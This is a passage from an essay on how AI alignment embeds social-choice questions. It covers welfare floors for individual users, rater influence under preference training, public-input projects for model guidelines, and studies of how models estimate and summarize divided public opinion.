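People also care how a model affects them, whatever voting rule it reflects. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) calculate a model's effect on each person. For every question with two possible answers, they multiply the strength of the person's preference for one answer by how far the model's probability of giving it exceeds one half. The person's welfare is the average of these products over all the questions, and it is negative if she would do better with a coin flip than with the model.

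They applied this to 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers, using 15 features to summarize what each person liked. Standard preference training left some of them worse off than a coin flip would, and so did a model that maximized average welfare. A developer can prevent this by setting a floor for each person's welfare, then maximizing the average within that limit. In effect, this gives extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below the floor. Raising the floor lowers the average, and this reduction comes from protecting a small number of people.

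Whether this tradeoff is justified depends on what those people want. The calculation counts any frustrated preference as a harm. Someone who enjoys cruel jokes about immigrants loses welfare when a model refuses to tell such jokes, and few people would think he deserves extra weight. The case for a floor seems much stronger if the harmed people are speakers of a small language who want answers they can understand.

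Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that standard training already distributes influence among raters. Under their assumptions, the trained model has the same average effect on each person as a system that picks a random rater for each question and follows her choice. A rater who supplies more comparisons is more likely to be picked. When raters always choose the answer they prefer, none of them can gain by lying, unlike the directors in the factory case. But the system can badly harm a few people who care a great deal about something when most raters lean slightly the other way.

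They leave open who should set the weights and floors. Their chatbot data come entirely from raters, so a floor based on that data wouldn't protect the tenant unless someone found out what she wanted.

### Counted, consulted or represented

A close match between a model's answers and a group's opinions doesn't show that the model represents the group. Rural Europeans' opinions matched the models' answers well, but probably nobody set out to speak for them. Conversely, a voter whose party always loses is still a member of the electorate, because membership depends on how her judgment enters the decision.

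Pretraining uses contributors' writing as data, weighted by the amount of text rather than the number of people, without consulting them. To consult people, a developer has to ask them how a model should behave, and they have to know why they are being asked. Raters are somewhere in between, because they know that their choices will train a model but may never learn what general rule those choices support.

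Authorizing someone means letting them speak in one's name, as the members of Hobbes's multitude authorize a ruler. Neither contributors nor the public have given developers that authority. Users accept terms of service and can switch to another assistant, but this is closer to choosing a product than to choosing who controls it.

People who can't authorize anyone to represent them still have interests that count. A court may appoint a lawyer for a child too young to choose one, and the lawyer then answers to the court for how well he represents her. A developer that claims to represent the people its model affects needs a similar check on how well it does so.

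Developers have sometimes tried to consult the public. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot, in a project called Collective Constitutional AI. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes through Polis, a website that finds groups of people who vote alike. The researchers turned statements with broad support across those groups into a list of principles, then trained one model on this list and another on principles Anthropic had written.

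About half the ideas in the public's list were also in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's list showed less social bias in tests than the one trained on Anthropic's, and did about as well in language and mathematics. The two models' political leanings were similar. Anthropic later added one principle about disability rights to Claude's guidelines, based on the project.

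OpenAI's 2025 collective alignment project began with the existing Model Spec, a document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. More than 1,000 people from several countries compared possible answers to sensitive requests, and OpenAI checked their preferences against the document. The preferences mostly matched it. Where they didn't, the company drafted changes, adopted some and rejected or postponed others.

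The main weakness of these projects is that the companies set the questions, chose how to combine the answers and were free to ignore the results, so the participants were consulted but didn't authorize anything. The number of participants is a smaller problem, since a random sample of 1,000 people can estimate a country's opinion to within about three percentage points.

Developers still mostly write their models' guidelines themselves. Anthropic's current constitution for Claude explains its reasons at length and describes how to weigh values against each other. It would be hard to produce such a document by voting on separate statements, because the majority's answers could contradict each other. A few authors can resolve the contradictions, but they wouldn't have the public's authority. Developers could come closer to having that authority by publishing a draft, letting a randomly selected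 assembly amend it, and agreeing in advance to adopt the result or explain publicly why they won't.

### One set of values or a spread of opinion

A model that acts needs a settled set of values. If an agent finds a way into a hospital's server, it has to either break in or leave the server alone, even if 95 percent of the public opposes breaking in and 5 percent supports it. People who rely on a model also need to know what it will refuse to do. And some opinions don't deserve a proportionate share of its answers. Santurkar and colleagues warn that matching a group's views more closely isn't always desirable, for example when those views are racist.

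These reasons are weaker when a user asks whether it is wrong to eat meat. An assistant that gives millions of people the same answer may shift opinion on a question that people have good reason to keep arguing about. Wightman and colleagues' results suggest the shift would often be towards the views of richer and better-educated people.

Halpern and colleagues describe several ways to preserve disagreement. A developer can train several reward models, each for a different part of the population. The assistant can then show answers for the different groups side by side, draft a statement that most people could accept, or follow the outlook a user chooses. It can also pick an outlook at random, but then each user sees only one. Developers can also adapt a model to each user, but it may then tell people mainly what they already believe.

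To show a range of opinion, a model needs an accurate estimate of what people think, and role-playing those people produces poor estimates. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), six models answered questions on eight issues as 640 imaginary citizens. Their answers missed real opinion by an average of 23 to 31 percentage points, and GPT-6-sol did no better than the much older GPT-4.1-mini. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, which used 59 questions about the economy, post-trained models playing members of different groups roughly doubled the real differences between the groups, while base models shrank them to about 70 percent of their real size.

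Models do better when they estimate opinion directly. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 correctly identified the direction of differences between groups about 79 to 83 percent of the time. This favors an assistant that describes how opinion is divided over one that speaks as many different people.

Percentages alone don't show a user why people disagree, so the assistant also has to summarize their reasons. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 models do this, using 3,000 written opinions from Americans on ten questions. The researchers trained a small model on people's ratings of summaries and used it to score how well each summary covered each opinion. Overall scores, which also included qualities such as neutrality, improved as the summarizing models received more opinions, but leveled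 off at about 100 opinions.

Two further tests used 1,000 opinions each, on tariffs and on how AI changes people's lives. The summaries covered people less well if those people thought their opinion differed from most Americans'. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was as large as 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. The researchers used a program to pick out opinions that were actually unusual, and the summaries covered these less well too, by 0.03 to 0.04 on average. Randomly chosen sets of the same size showed almost no gap, so the small size of the sets alone doesn't explain it.

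Surprisingly, the two minorities hardly overlapped. One person who felt out of step had written only that they weren't sure what tariffs would do, as many others had. The exact size of the gaps is uncertain because the scoring model's ratings correlated with people's at only about 0.48. Still, a developer that relies on summaries to show the range of opinion should check whether those summaries leave out people who already feel that nobody agrees with them.

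Assistants already differ in how they handle political disagreement. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), researchers had six models write about 107 issues in Sweden's 2026 election. GPT's texts were mostly balanced or ambivalent on 77 of the issues, while Grok's mostly supported the proposal on 50. The proposals came from different political directions, so Grok's support for them doesn't show that it leans left or right.

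A developer whose model gives balanced answers still has to choose values, because someone must decide which questions deserve balance. An assistant that presents both sides of the minimum wage debate shouldn't do the same for slavery, and people disagree about many cases in between. Developers could ask the people their models affect where to draw this line. That one decision would settle how a model answers thousands of questions, and people could judge it without agreeing on the answers.
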